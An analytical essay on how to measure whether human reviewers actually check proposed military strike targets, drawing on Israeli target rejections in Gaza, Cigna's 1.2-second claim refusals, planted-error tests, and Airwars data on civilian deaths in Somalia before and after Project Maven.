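The share of proposed targets that reviewers reject seems a natural measure of their work, because a reviewer who approves every target has no effect on which ones are approved. In May 2025 Israeli defence officials said that hundreds of potential targets in Gaza had failed at the approval stages, according to Ynetnews' *IDF: Hundreds of Gaza targets rejected*. They did not say how many targets were reviewed or over what period, so the share rejected cannot be calculated from their statement.

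Suppose "hundreds" means 300. If the army struck 300 targets in the same period, reviewers rejected half of the proposals. If the 300 rejections were spread over most of 2025, when the army reported striking about 19,530 targets in Gaza, reviewers rejected 1.5 percent. The officials said reviewers rejected the proposals because of excessive harm to civilians or the possible presence of hostages. The rejections are therefore some evidence that staff considered who else was in a building, but not that they caught misidentified targets.

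Even an exact rejection rate would be hard to interpret. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. Careful reviewers might reject exactly those 100, while reviewers who rejected 100 at random would catch about ten of the errors and approve the other 90. The rejection rate is 10 percent in both cases. A low rate could likewise mean that analysts had already removed the bad proposals or that reviewers approved whatever they received. It would help to know how the rate changed when the pace rose. If reviewers rejected 10 percent of targets in quiet weeks and 1 percent in busy ones, with the same analysts proposing them, they were probably checking less in the busy weeks.

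### What Cigna's records settled

Time-stamped logs can replace an estimate of available review time with the actual time, and a case from American health insurance shows how far apart the two can be. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) draws on internal records from the insurer Cigna. A program flagged claims for treatments that Cigna did not accept for the diagnosis, and the company's doctors signed off on the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

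That is only about 100 hours of work. Suppose an outsider knew the number of refusals and learned that 50 doctors (an invented headcount) worked eight hours a day for 40 days. The outsider would calculate that the doctors had 16,000 hours, or 3.2 minutes per claim, which is 160 times the recorded average. The arithmetic could be correct and the estimate still far too high, because the doctors would have spent more than 99 percent of their time on other work.

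Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the records showed that the doctors had not read the patients' files, but not whether their refusals were wrong. Cigna defended the system as a way to speed up payment for routine, low-cost care and pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment. If the mismatches were as simple as Cigna suggested, a doctor who read every file might often have made the same decision.

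A military log could record which sources each reviewer opened and which warnings they dismissed, as well as the time. For the first day of the Iran war, it could show how many other targets went ahead despite the same warning about old intelligence. But a log cannot prove that someone read an open file. If commanders required at least ten minutes per target, some staff might leave the file open for ten minutes and do something else.

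### Planted errors and second reviews

Armies could measure how well reviewers catch errors by adding files with known mistakes to the queue. Airports use this method with baggage scanners, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. An army would need a reliable way to remove the planted targets before anyone attacked them.

A small test would measure reviewers' accuracy too imprecisely. If they caught 18 of 20 planted errors, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent, while catching 180 of 200 would narrow the range to about 85 to 94 percent. With the larger test, an army could compare busy days with quiet ones and measure how much accuracy its reviewers lose when they have less time.

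The planted errors would also have to resemble real ones. A wrong digit in a set of coordinates tests whether reviewers are paying attention. A test of whether they would have caught the mistake at Minab would need a school with a plausible but outdated military record and nothing in the file to reveal the error.

An army can also estimate how many errors remain by having two teams review the same files. Suppose one team finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's errors, so its 15 are probably about half of all the errors, which would make 30 in total. Together the teams found 25, leaving about five. But this works only if the teams miss errors independently. In the Belgrade case, two teams that both trusted the database would have agreed that there was no error.

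### Civilian harm as a measure

Counting civilian deaths tests the result of the whole process, but armies often don't do it. Just Security writes that the Israeli army rarely tried to count the civilians its attacks in Gaza had killed, so officers could not tell whether their estimates were accurate. The army could have counted deaths after an attack without the time pressure that might excuse a brief check beforehand.

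The American military normally assesses strikes in three stages. According to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026), it finished the first two for Minab within a week. By early July it had not ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. An American official told CNN that a separate investigation had replaced it. Other sources said that both could have gone ahead at the same time, and that CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what the investigators learned from interviews. Commanders were still attacking Iran and could have used those findings to avoid similar mistakes.

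Outside groups have tried to provide the missing information. In November 2026 Airwars published a study of American strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Maven's image recognition arrived at an air base there. The table uses figures from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's version of the study. The deaths per strike are calculated from the first two rows.

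| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to U.S. forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came with the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

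The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. The share rose from one in seven of 64 strikes, or about nine, to one in five of 153, or about 31. If the risk had stayed the same and the strikes were independent, a difference at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time.

The rules also changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The administration loosened the standard for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each.

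Maven may still have contributed, since one of its purposes was to find more targets. Its first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because much of the training footage came from there. Shabibi finds no evidence that the software reduced harm, and the data support that modest conclusion better than the claim that it increased harm.

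The study cannot connect the deaths to review time because it has no figures for reviewers or hours. A fairer test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, and would also compare the time reviewers spent on each. Outsiders cannot make that comparison because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.
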